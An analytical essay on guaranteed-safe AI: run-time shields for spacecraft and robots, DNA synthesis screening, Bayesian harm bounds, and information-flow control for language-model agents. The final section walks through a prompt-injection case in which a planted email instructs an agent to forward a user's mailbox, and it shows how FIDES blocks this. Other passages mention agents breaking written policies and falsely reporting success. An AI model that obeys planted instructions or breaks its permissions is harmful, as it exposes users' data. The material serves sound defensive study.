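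Dunlap and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind for craft that stay within a maximum distance. Their derivation subtracts accelerations from the thrust limit without first dividing the thrust by the craft's mass. When the thrust is divided by the 12-kilogram mass, the condition fails for the case they simulate, which allows distances up to 10 kilometres and a speed limit that rises twice as steeply. The condition requires an acceleration of 0.286 metres per second squared, but the thrusters supply only 0.083. Their shield may still be safe, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a separate cap of 10 metres per second along each axis excludes the worst case. Still, the error shows that even a half-page proof behind a shield is part of the trusted base.

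### Why the size of the network drops out

Let *f*(*x*, *u*) be the state one step after *x* under command *u*. Let *S* be a set of states that all obey the rule, and let *b* be a backup controller such that *f*(*x*, *b*(*x*)) is in *S* whenever *x* is. The shield passes the policy's command *u* if *f*(*x*, *u*) is in *S*, and otherwise applies *b*(*x*). The general theorem is that a system that starts in *S* then stays in *S* at every later step, whatever the policy does.

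We can prove this by induction. When a step begins in *S*, the shield either passes the policy's command, after checking that the next state is in *S*, or applies the backup *b*, which we chose to keep the state in *S*. Either way, the next step also begins in *S*.

The theorem assumes that *f* is correct, that the shield has the correct current state, that it finishes its calculation in time, and that every command reaches the thrusters through it. A full proof also has to cover the moments between commands, when the craft could briefly exceed the limit. The theorem assumes nothing about the policy, which could have 512 neurons or a trillion and could even have been trained to break the rule. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers can also change the policy without repeating the verification.

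For docking, a guarantee doesn't require a proof about the agent's own network, contrary to what the sceptic claims. The competition's tools tried to prove that the network is safe by itself for 40 seconds. The shield theorem doesn't prove that, and from some starting points the network isn't safe. Kresse and colleagues simulated it 1,000 times from a circle 130 metres from the target, outside the region that their proofs cover, and it was unsafe in 4.8% of the runs. A shield could still keep the craft within the limit from there, even though no verification tool could certify the network.

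### Backup controllers and the Simplex architecture

A 1996 report from Carnegie Mellon University describes the *Simplex architecture*, in which an unverified advanced controller performs the task, a simple backup controller can keep the system safe, and a monitor determines when to switch between them.

In a shielded system, the advanced controller may be a person, and nobody has to verify that person's behavior. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, an automatic system that the air force had begun installing in late 2014 rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

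When the safe set is too hard to write down, the monitor can use simulation to check whether a state is in it. It predicts the next state under the policy's command and then simulates the backup controller from there. The command passes if every simulated state satisfies the rule and the last one lies in a small *backup set* that engineers have already proved invariant. If a command fails, the backup controller takes over, which is safe because the previous command passed the same test.

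Dunlap and colleagues use parking orbits as the backup set for docking. If *p* = *ny*/2 and *q* = −2*nx*, the craft drifts round the target on an ellipse forever without using fuel. At its closest point, *r* metres away, it moves at 2*nr*, which is 0.2 metres per second below the competition's speed limit. The margin is larger everywhere else on the ellipse.

The backup controller can also be an untrusted black box that proposes recovery paths, as long as the monitor checks each proposal and stores the last one that passed. If the next proposal fails the check, the system follows the stored path to the backup set.

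These variants differ in speed and smoothness. In simulations by Dunlap and colleagues, shields that simulated a backup path took 11 to 13 times as long to compute as a simple switch with a known safe set. Using barrier functions to choose the nearest safe command took about three times as long as the simple switch and interfered more gently. The switch that relied on simulated paths also *chattered*, flipping rapidly between the two controllers, which can wear out actuators.

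### Docking experiments

A guarantee that holds for every policy does not show how well a policy works behind the shield. To study this, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies on docking and on balancing a pendulum in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. In their two-dimensional docking task, the craft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres away, has the same speed limit as in the competition, and docks if it comes within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second.

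The table covers one training algorithm and a simple switching shield. Each row averages results from ten policies, each tested 100 times with the shield and 100 times without it. A step lasts one second.

| How the policy learned | Docked with shield | Docked without | Steps the shield overrode | Steps in violation without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 269 of 451 | 132 of 261 |
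| No shield, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.0 of 763 | 1.1 of 759 |
| Shield, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 of 349 | 155 of 230 |
| Shield, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.1 of 710 | 1.2 of 703 |
| Shield, learning from the corrected commands | 0% | 0% | 371 of 371 | 18 of 18 |

The shield barely affected policies that had learned to respect the limit, because it intervened about once per run. The policies in the last row never docked. The shield kept them within the limit by overriding them at practically every step, but they had learned nothing useful. Policies trained with a second algorithm docked in fewer than 6% of tests under every arrangement, a failure that a shield couldn't fix.

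Policies trained behind the shield without a penalty also came to depend on it. In the table, the shield overrode them in 69% of steps, and without it they broke the limit in 67%. Hamilton and colleagues found that such policies docked 92% of the time with a shield that simulated a backup path, but only 34% with that shield switched off. Dependence varied with the random seed, and penalties made it less likely.

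Relying on the shield affects the guarantee as well as performance, because it keeps the system at the edge of the safe set, where a small error in the model is enough to break the rule. The theorem covers such policies only if the model has no errors or the shield allows for them. Hobbs and colleagues accordingly recommend run-time assurance as a supplement to some confidence in the main controller, not a substitute for it.

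Kresse and colleagues' repaired controllers change the original commands only in certain cells of the state space. The repairs work like a shield that the designer builds into the policy in advance, so the spacecraft needs no monitor during flight. Kresse and colleagues estimate that patching every cell in the safe region from which a single step could break the rule would take at least 87,000 additional small lookup tables per controller, whereas their own repairs took between none and about 6,400.

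### Robots with many joints

Robots are a harder test than the docking craft because they have many more state variables and no equations describe them exactly. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield placed between learned policies and two real robots, a seven-joint arm and the Unitree H1, a 19-joint humanoid. At each step, the shield picks the command closest to the policy's that keeps joint position, speed and torque within limits and prevents parts of the robot from hitting each other.

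On the arm, the shield eliminated violations. On the humanoid, it reduced them from 10.04 per second to 0.80, even though the policy had already been trained with safety constraints. The shield reduced performance only slightly when no limit was active. Under aggressive walking commands, the shielded humanoid operated for longer because it avoided the shutdowns that violations trigger.

There were no violations in simulation. Muraccioli and colleagues attribute the remaining ones on the real humanoid to forces that the shield estimated imperfectly, probably including the impact of each footstep. They also calculate how a bounded error weakens the guarantee. If unmodelled forces change a joint's acceleration by at most δ, and the shield makes the joint approach its speed limit at rate λ, then the joint can exceed the limit by at most δ/λ. For example, if δ is 2 radians per second squared and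 λ is 10 per second, the joint can exceed its limit by at most 0.2 radians per second. Relying on this weaker guarantee requires knowing δ.

The humanoid shield uses a separate barrier for each limit instead of computing a safe set for the whole robot, so the calculation is fast enough to run at every step. But there is no proof that a single command can always satisfy all the barriers. If no command can, the guarantee no longer holds and the robot relies on other fallbacks. The limits also cover only the robot's joints and body parts, so the shield would not stop it from walking into a bystander.

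### What a shield needs

Finding the safe set is the main obstacle in high dimensions, because a table of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, as does the number of cells in Kresse and colleagues' controllers. Hobbs and colleagues say that methods for finding invariant sets generally don't scale to complex systems, and that the sets they find may be much smaller than necessary, so the shield intervenes too often. Verification is still difficult, but the difficulty now depends on the plant instead of the policy, which is a great improvement when the plant is simple and the policy is huge.

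Knowing the safe set in advance can make a controller much faster to verify and repair. On a simplified cruise-control task, Kresse and colleagues needed an average of 163 seconds when they specified only which states were collisions, but 3 seconds when they supplied the exact set of states from which a collision is unavoidable.

Simulating a backup path avoids the table, but the prediction becomes less reliable the further ahead it goes. Another option is to learn the safe set, as in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), which trains networks in a simulator to approximate it. One filter in the paper's experiments allowed no violations, but the learned approximations have no formal guarantees. A guarantee would require verifying the network that represents the safe set, which is the same problem as checking a learned certificate.

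Safety results can also depend on how the filter was trained. *FAITH* (2026), which learns a filter for robots with many joints, reports a safety score of 100% for a policy trained through the finished filter. The score was 97.7% in a variant whose filter had learned without data from the backup controller.

The shield also depends on accurate measurements of the docking craft's state. An error of one metre in measured distance shifts the speed limit by only 2 millimetres per second, but an error in measured speed carries over in full to the comparison with that limit. At the fastest permitted start, the margin is 7 millimetres per second, so a speed sensor that reads 10 millimetres per second too low would hide a violation.

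Disturbances reduce the same margin. If both thrusters could be off by a tenth of a newton, the craft's speed after one second could differ from the prediction by 12 millimetres per second. A shield can allow for this by keeping a buffer of that size below the limit, though it would then have to brake immediately from the fastest start. If the disturbance is unbounded, no buffer is large enough. The shield can use a set of possible next states instead of a single prediction, just as guaranteed-safe AI uses sets of probability distributions. The set must be guaranteed to contain the true next state.

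Finally, every state in the set must have a safe fallback. Providing one takes care even for aircraft. Pulling up saves a diving F-16 but would endanger one that is refuelling from a tanker or landing, so the designers disabled the system in those situations. They ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, because pilots would switch off a system that took over without reason. Hobbs and colleagues also describe how fallbacks can conflict. For example, a drone that climbs to avoid the ground may leave its permitted airspace.

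Sometimes every available fallback is bad, and the best choice is the least bad one. In an experiment from *FAITH*, a humanoid has to keep out of a forbidden region while someone pushes it. If the push is too hard, the humanoid stops trying to stay upright and falls away from the region, protecting its head and hands.

### Fallbacks for trading, negotiating and coding agents

A spacecraft can wait safely in a parking orbit because nothing there changes in a way that endangers it. An AI agent that trades, negotiates or writes code may have no equivalent safe state, since its surroundings keep changing after it stops acting.

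Suppose an agent has borrowed $10,000 worth of shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. If it does nothing and the price quadruples, it loses $30,000, and the price could keep rising without limit. Buying the shares back immediately would end the risk, but the price might be terrible, and in a panic there may be no sellers. So neither doing nothing nor closing the position is safe from every state.

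A negotiating agent that stays silent may miss a deadline or appear to refuse, and it can't withdraw a fact it has already disclosed. The relevant state includes what the other side believes, which the shield can't observe. A coding agent is better off because it can restore the last version of the program that passed its tests. But this won't recover customer records that the faulty version deleted or make a leaked password secret again.

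Defenders of shielding can reply that a shield doesn't have to cover everything the agent does. Designers can choose a narrow domain, allow only reversible actions, and write rules strict enough that doing nothing is always safe. They could limit the trading agent to shares that it pays for in full. It can then never lose more than it has invested, whatever the market does, and leaving its positions alone can't break that rule. A spending cap works the same way. Suppose the shield keeps a running total of payments and refuses any that would take the total above $500. The states with a total of at most $500 then form an invariant set, and paying nothing is the backup controller. That shield has one state variable, needs no model of the agent, and works for an agent of any size, provided that every payment goes through it.

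I find this reply convincing for limits on quantities that software can count.

Shielding does much less for a rule such as "do not mislead the customer", because no program can reliably test whether the next message would break it. Strict rules also make an agent less useful. Signing a contract, sending a payment and publishing a program are hard or impossible to undo, but they are often the reason for using an agent. A designer can require a person to approve each of these actions, but then the guarantee depends on that person's judgement, and the agent can work only as fast as they can review its requests.

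## Verifying outcomes against a world model: DNA synthesis screening

A DNA synthesizer builds DNA molecules to order from a customer's text sequence. A delivered molecule is hard to take back, so any safety check has to come before the machine starts. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that such machines should operate only with a proof of safety, and Dalrymple and colleagues took up the example. The case is easy in one way, because refusing an order is nearly always a safe fallback, which a trading agent may not have. However, it is hard to state what the machine must refuse.

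### Two theorems about one machine

Dalrymple and colleagues give two very different versions of the example. Their list of easy early projects includes synthesizers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", and they say such projects need no complex specification or world model. Later they describe an AI "bioengineering agent" that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. The agent's world model is the relationship between molecular structures and disease.

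The early project treats a DNA sequence as text written in four letters, so a program can compare each order with a list of forbidden strings. The theorem is that the machine never makes a sequence containing a string on the list. It involves no biology, and existing methods for verifying software could probably prove it. The check works like the docking shield, with refusal as the backup action, so the guarantee holds whether a student or a large neural network designed the sequence.

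The trusted base still includes the machine. Andrew Dickson objects that a buyer can't tell whether a synthesizer matches the one in the proof, since its circuits could contain a defect or a back door. Nora Ammann replies that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system, though she concedes that the hardware also needs protection against tampering. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware, and they propose devices that erase their own secret keys when somebody tampers with them. These are hard engineering problems, but solving them doesn't require predicting what a molecule does in a human body.

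The bigger weakness of a forbidden list is its coverage. There are 4¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) possible sequences of just 100 letters, and the theorem doesn't protect against a harmful one that nobody has listed.

Omohundro answers critics by replacing the list of banned sequences with a list of approved ones. A biosafety board approves certain sequences, and the machine makes only those. The proof is no harder than before, and the machine refuses unknown hazards by default. But the board has to judge which sequences are harmful, and a laboratory can't make anything new until the board has examined it. That might be acceptable for a machine that makes a few standard products, but a research laboratory would lose much of the reason for owning one.

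People want a DNA synthesis machine that never makes anything harmful and still makes everything useful. Proving that a machine does this requires premises about what each molecule can do, and those premises have to come from a world model.

### How reliable screening is now

Many companies that sell synthetic DNA already compare orders with databases of known hazards. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that these companies' screening practices vary substantially. It recommends building tamper-resistant screening into the small synthesizers that laboratories can own, because those machines bypass the companies' checks.

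Database comparisons are weakest on hazards that resemble nothing in the database. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) measured this weakness on a sample of 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins. Each of ten tests left one biological family of toxins out of the screener's data, then checked whether the screener caught members of that family. A simple similarity search could meet its target for missed toxins only by flagging every harmless protein too. A screener that added the outputs of five language models and a comparison of text descriptions missed no toxins and raised one false alarm across all ten tests.

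However, the tests favored the better screener, because the language models read database entries that describe what each protein does. A newly designed sequence has no such entry, or only one that its designer wrote. The tests were also small, with 5 to 29 toxins in each family, and catching 29 out of 29 is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 10%.

Hasan also calculated a guarantee, using a statistical method called *conformal risk control*. Suppose a screener has scored 55 known toxins, and it flags anything that scores at least as high as the lowest of them. If a new toxin comes from the same population, each of the 56 is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance of missing the new one is at most 1 in 56, or about 1.8%. Improving that guarantee requires more known toxins, not a better scoring method, and certifying a miss rate of 0.1% takes at least 999.

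A toxin from an unfamiliar family doesn't come from the same population, so the guarantee must include an extra term for how much the new scores differ from the old ones. Hasan estimated this term at between 19 and 44 percentage points, which raised the certified ceiling from the 5% target to between 24% and 49%. Even those ceilings depend on a coarse estimate that required scores from the left-out toxins, and no such scores exist for a hazard that is still unknown.

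Screens for AI-designed sequences are at an earlier stage. *PEN-STACK* (2026) describes a set of tools for language-model agents that design changes to genomes, including a screen that runs before any design leaves the system. The screen classified all eight test designs as expected, but those designs were part of the specification for its rules. The paper claims no certification, and the screen's developers haven't measured how often it errs on new designs.

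Predicting harm from a sequence alone is even harder. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving arbitrary DNA safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists don't know the function of about 40% of human RNA. The thousand-year figure is rhetorical, but none of these screening results provides anything close to a sound model of what an arbitrary sequence can do.

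### How errors in the model accumulate

Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound of (1 − *e*)ⁿ for *n* steps if a world model is wrong with probability at most *e* per step. This bound shrinks quickly as *n* grows unless *e* is tiny.

| Chance of error per step | Guarantee over 1,000 steps | Guarantee over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% |
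| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 99% |

The steps don't have to be independent, but *e* must cap the chance of an error at each step given that no error has happened yet. The chance of getting through all *n* steps without an error is then a product of *n* factors, each at least 1 − *e*. If *e* caps only the overall chance of an error at each step, we can conclude only that the probability is at least 1 − *ne*, which is zero when *e* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000. Both bounds are minimums, and the true probability may be much higher because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm.

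For a DNA synthesis company, a step is an order. If one order in 100,000 were hazardous and the screen missed 5% of those, the chance of a harmful mistake would be 5 in ten million per order. The company would then have a 99.5% chance of filling 10,000 orders without making a harmful mistake.

That calculation assumes hazardous orders are accidental. Someone who wants a hazardous product can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is 64%. The company therefore has to notice repeated attempts as well as judge each order.

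Splitting operation into shorter periods, with fresh verification after each, makes each proof easier but reduces the total risk only if someone improves the model between periods. Ten periods of 1,000 steps with the same model carry as much total risk as one period of 10,000.

Redundancy is more promising. Two independent screens that each miss 5% of hazards would together miss only 0.25%. But screens that use the same database tend to miss the same hazards, so a second one adds very little.

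### Whether anyone can know the error rate

Testing can establish a small *e* when many tests can be run and conditions stay the same. But nobody can run millions of trials to see whether a sequence harms people, so the estimate has to come from laboratory experiments and comparisons with known molecules. Applying that evidence to a new sequence requires another model, which may also be wrong. Eventually the calculation has to rest on an untested assumption.

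In an open world, screening must also handle unfamiliar cases, and Hasan's results suggest that this problem can be large even within one well-studied class of proteins.

Optimisation makes the problem worse. Suppose a model is wrong about one plan in a million, and its errors make bad plans look excellent. An AI that searches ten million plans will find about ten of these, and may well choose one because it looks so good. The model's error rate on the chosen plan could therefore be close to 1, even though it is one in a million on typical plans. A useful bound on the model's error has to cover the cases that the AI or an attacker selects.

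*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes a broader argument. For any algorithm that labels every possible agent safe or unsafe, the paper uses the same kind of self-reference as Panigrahy and Sharan to construct an agent that does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. The argument doesn't estimate the error rate on agents that people build. It is even less relevant to DNA, because a molecule can't run the screening program and change its behaviour in response.

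The paper considers the reply that an algorithm could be restricted to a small collection of agents, and argues that recognising which agents belong to the collection is essentially the same problem. This is too pessimistic, because a developer can permit only agents from a fixed list and check each agent against it, just as a synthesizer can with sequences.

### More cautious models

If nobody can establish a small *e* for a precise model, a looser model may be safer. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a *nondeterministic* model of people, which allows for everything a person might do without assigning probabilities.

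This works very well for orders, because the proof about the forbidden list holds even if the model lets the customer submit any order. It works badly for what happens after delivery. If the model lets the customer do anything with the product, a great many useful molecules could contribute to some harm, and the machine would have to refuse to make any of them.

Ammann suggests a similar approach for viruses. She argues that a model could guarantee that a virus can't infect people by checking every protein the virus can make against every protein on the surface of human cells, and showing that no pair would let the virus in. The model wouldn't have to predict the course of an illness. She accepts that this test would also reject some beneficial gene therapies. Her proposal is an example of how to over-approximate biology, but its soundness depends on knowing every way into a cell and predicting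 each interaction correctly. It also covers only infection, and a toxin can do harm without infecting anyone.

A monitor can check some of the model's assumptions while the system runs. This is useful even when there is a proof, because the proof holds only if its assumptions do. For a synthesizer, the monitor could check that the hazard list is current, that nobody has tampered with the device, and that incoming orders resemble those used to calibrate the screen. Monitoring the outcome itself is much less useful here than in a vehicle, because by the time anyone observes that a molecule is harmful, the machine has already made it.

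### Bayesian bounds on harm

Instead of choosing one world model, a system can keep many and weight them by how well they explain the data. In Bayesian statistics, each theory starts with a *prior* weight. As data arrive, the weight rises or falls according to how probable the theory made those data, and the result is the *posterior* weight. Suppose that three theories about a proposed action have these posterior weights:

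| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of harm according to the theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

The weighted average is a 0.78% chance of harm. If C is the true theory, that estimate is disastrously low.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) bound the true chance of harm by using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. They rank the theories by posterior weight, choose a cut-off α, and keep a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory predicts.

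Their theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds at every time, provided that α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight. The proof resembles the supermartingale argument for certificates. If the data come from the true theory, the reciprocal of that theory's posterior weight never rises on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. If it never grows that much, the true theory keeps more than δ times its prior weight, which is enough to pass the cut-off. The most pessimistic remaining theory then predicts at least as much harm as the true one.

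In the example, a cut-off α of 0.05 keeps A and B and gives a bound of 1%. A cut-off of 0.005 keeps all three theories and gives a bound of 60%. If each theory has a prior weight of one third, the 1% bound holds with about 85% confidence and the 60% bound with about 98.5%. Greater confidence requires including less likely theories. With a million theories of equal prior weight and a target of 99% confidence, α has to be below one in a hundred million, so a theory with almost no support could block an action.

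The theorem is attractive because it doesn't require the true theory to be known or the data to be independent. Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for independent data from an unchanging source, but it applies only after an unspecified amount of data. Both versions depend on the assumption that the true theory is on the system's list with a prior weight above zero. If it isn't, the best theory on the list might explain all past data and still be badly wrong about harm.

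Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a game where that assumption is true by design. An agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 turns, and a hidden string of ten bits, one of 1,024 possible strings, determines the average rewards. If a reward is too high, the game explodes and the agent dies. With α near zero, the most cautious setting, the safety check rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. With α near 1, the check rejected few actions, and the agent often died. Intermediate settings did about as well as averaging over the theories.

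The game also shows why limiting the risk of each action isn't enough. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 turns would be 93%.

In real applications, computing exact posterior weights is usually infeasible, so a neural network would have to estimate them, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit the network's errors. Records of harm may also be unreliable. While the recording system works, the theories "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" predict the same data, so no amount of data can distinguish them. A sufficiently cautious system keeps both theories and can refuse a first attempt to tamper with the records if it counts tampering as harm.

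For DNA, the list of theories would have to include a correct account of how sequences affect living things. Nobody can confirm that the list includes one, and the theorem gives no way to check.

### Scientist AI

In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit developing a design called Scientist AI. Its central component, the *Predictor*, estimates the probability that statements about the world are true and has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal case for the Predictor's safety.

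The design is meant to prevent the Predictor from imitating people. Its training data would record most text as an event, such as "this author claimed that X", and leave the truth of X as a separate question for the Predictor to estimate. Training would reward the Predictor for matching the Bayesian posterior and never for what happens after somebody uses its answers. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of a specified harm compared with withholding it. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer.

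The theorem concerns the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the risk of harm above a chosen limit even with the guardrail in place. Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors by how well they score in training, and prove that

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. *C* is a limit on how much training can multiply that share within a group. If at most one in a trillion Predictors in each group is dangerous, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a billion.

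The algebra is short, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumptions. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* should be tiny because large-scale harm would require many coordinated mistakes. They illustrate this with a mental-health chatbot that would have to let through 100 bad turns with each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, only a fraction of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes all 10,000. As they point out, the theorem doesn't assume independence. A single shared flaw could cause all the mistakes at once, and then the share might be nearer 1%. They also acknowledge that neither *C* nor *R* can be computed directly in practice, and that experiments could refute a claim that *R* is small but couldn't certify it.

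This argument fits DNA screening poorly because the theorem is meant for harms that need many mistakes or very large ones, and approving one dangerous order could be enough to cause harm.

The guarantee is also relative to the ideal posterior rather than to the world. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes due to missing data, and treat whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard as a separate question. If the data contain nothing about a new biological mechanism, even a perfectly honest Predictor could approve a sequence that uses it. Scientist AI therefore addresses the important concern that the model will deceive its users, but does not narrow the gap between the model and the world.

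Small risks can also add up. The guardrail measures risk in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. A thousand answers that each add 0.01 to the log-odds could together raise a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a further assumption about the system's whole period of use. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls, which seems sensible because the theorem leaves so much to those measures.

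### The critics and the replies

Dickson mainly objects that the necessary models don't exist. He argues that to predict precisely how a new virus affects a person, scientists would have to simulate a whole body, with its 36 trillion cells. By comparison, he notes, a leading simulation from 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Ammann replies that the model behind a guarantee has to be sound but doesn't have to be precise.

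Ammann is right about the logic, since the cruise-control proof worked without predicting a car's exact path. But she hasn't shown that anyone can build a sound model of biology that still permits useful products, and she says her own plan for biosecurity is too hard for current capabilities. Her reply therefore doesn't refute Dickson's pessimism about the near term.

Dickson is less convincing about data. He points out that a Google project spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so complete measurements of a body are a distant prospect. Ammann answers that complete measurements matter only for exact predictions. Her answer is stronger than she makes it for DNA screening, because a screen should protect everybody and so needs limits that hold for all human bodies. Detailed measurements of one body would contribute little to finding those limits.

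They also disagree about the value of a partial guarantee. Ammann says critics wrongly assume that the only choices are certainty and no guarantee. Dickson responds that a machine with even a 1% chance of producing a weapon is unacceptable, and that a 50% guarantee would probably take almost as much modelling as one close to 100%. Hasan's work produced certified ceilings without simulating any biology, which counts against Dickson's claim about modelling. But those ceilings were as high as 49%, which tends to support Dickson's view that the guarantees within reach are too weak for this purpose.

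Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that a world model only moves the problem. He would rather people work directly on *threat modelling*, listing what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that might be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and testing doesn't avoid the problem, because testers also have to assume that test conditions resemble those of use. Writing the assumptions down lets regulators and outside experts challenge them, and much of what Hatfield-Dodds wants from threat modelling could go into the same document.

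Even if we accept this reply, some assumptions are safer than others. The forbidden-list theorem depends on the software and hardware of one machine, which engineers can inspect, while the theorem that the machine never makes anything harmful depends on an account of biology that nobody has. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure some property, then presumably no other method can ensure it either. They may be right, but that would be a reason to choose a more modest property, not to expect the ambitious proof to succeed.

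They also suggest that a world model may be easier to understand than an AI's policy, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for winning. This supports using guaranteed-safe AI in software and much of engineering, where people wrote the rules or have tested them for decades. In biology people are still discovering the rules, so understanding the world model isn't yet easier than understanding the AI.

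## Restricting what a language-model agent can do through its tools

When a language-model agent sends an email or pays an invoice, the model only writes a request, and an ordinary program carries it out. That program can also block the request. People wrote both the program and the tools, so their rules are known, unlike those of biology.

A restricted interface uses this program to guarantee that certain actions never happen, whatever text the model produces. Companies already sell such guarantees. They work for models of any size, but they cover only the agent's actions, not the consequences of those actions. They can also greatly reduce the number of tasks the agent completes.

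### A gate outside the model

The simplest way to restrict an agent is to permit only certain tool calls. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gateway that sits between an agent and its tools and blocks every call that no written policy allows. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates its full release to 3 March 2026. A typical policy lets a customer-service agent use the refund tool only for amounts under $500. Network controls stop the agent from reaching the tool any other way.

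The AWS engineer Marc Brooker argues for this approach in *Agent Safety is a Box* (2026). If the gateway allows one refund per order, capped at the purchase price, the shop can calculate the most it could lose to refunds without knowing anything about the model.

Permissions are useful even when nobody is attacking the agent. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that many tools run any well-formed request, so an agent that cancels a non-refundable booking gets no error message and may report success. In *NOMOS* (2026), an undefended agent with 26 billion parameters broke its written policy, even read leniently, in 36.8% of the calls that changed something.

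A rule such as "never send private files to outsiders" is harder to enforce, because the program has to track where the text in an outgoing email came from.

### One request through FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent design that tracks where data came from, mainly to stop *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in an email or document that the agent will read. The model may follow them because it receives instructions and data as the same kind of text.

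FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When a tool or model combines data, the result is untrusted if any input was, and only people who could read every input may read it. Computer scientists have studied this technique, *information-flow control*, since the 1970s.

Suppose a user asks the email agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to her manager:

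1. The request comes from the user, so FIDES labels it trusted. The *planner*, the language model that chooses the tools, asks for the emails.
2. Anyone could have written to the user, so FIDES labels the emails untrusted. It lists each email's sender and recipients as its readers. It then stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner asks a second language model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable. FIDES stores the summary in another variable and labels it untrusted. Ben could read one of the emails and Carla another, but only the user and her manager could read all three, so only those two may read the summary.
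4. The planner asks to send the summary to the manager. The program checks the labels, inserts the text and sends the message.

The program can make two checks at the last step, and this message passes both. The *trusted action* check requires that the planner had received only trusted data when it chose the action. The *permitted flow* check requires that every recipient is allowed to read the data.

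Suppose one email contains a planted instruction to forward the mailbox to an outside address. In the run above, the planner never receives that instruction. The second model reads it and may write a bad summary, but it can't send anything. If the planner had opened the variable and read the emails itself, it might have followed the instruction and issued a call to forward the mailbox. The program wouldn't run that call because it would fail both checks. The planner would have chosen it after reading untrusted text, and the recipient isn't allowed to read the user's other emails.

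Sometimes the planner needs information from the emails, such as whether anyone has asked for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no. A planted instruction could make that answer wrong, but a yes or no can't carry new instructions to the planner, so a policy may let the planner act on the answer.

CaMeL, a similar design from Google DeepMind, has the planner write its whole plan as a short program before any tool runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the planner sees only the user's request, so planted text can change the values in the plan but not its steps.

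### What the labels guarantee

Costa and colleagues show that this kind of tracking can enforce a property called *explicit secrecy*. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two possible states of all the stored data, which agree on everything public but may differ in their secrets. Let *g* be the combined effect of the tool calls in one run. Explicit secrecy requires that:

if *d*₁ and *d*₂ agree on all public data, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) do too

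In other words, the calls never copy secret information into a public place, but the choice and timing of calls can still reveal something about it. If an agent posts a public message only when a confidential report is favourable, anyone who sees the message learns that it was, even if the message contains no text from the report. Costa and colleagues rejected a stronger property that covers the choice of calls because it would practically forbid an agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret.

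The formal argument treats the model as an arbitrary function from text to text, so it does not depend on the number of parameters. As with the docking shield, each allowed step preserves the property and a blocked step changes nothing. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested another set of limits by simulating a completely compromised model. For 609 combinations of task and attack, the test software inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the run, and no data reached the attacker.

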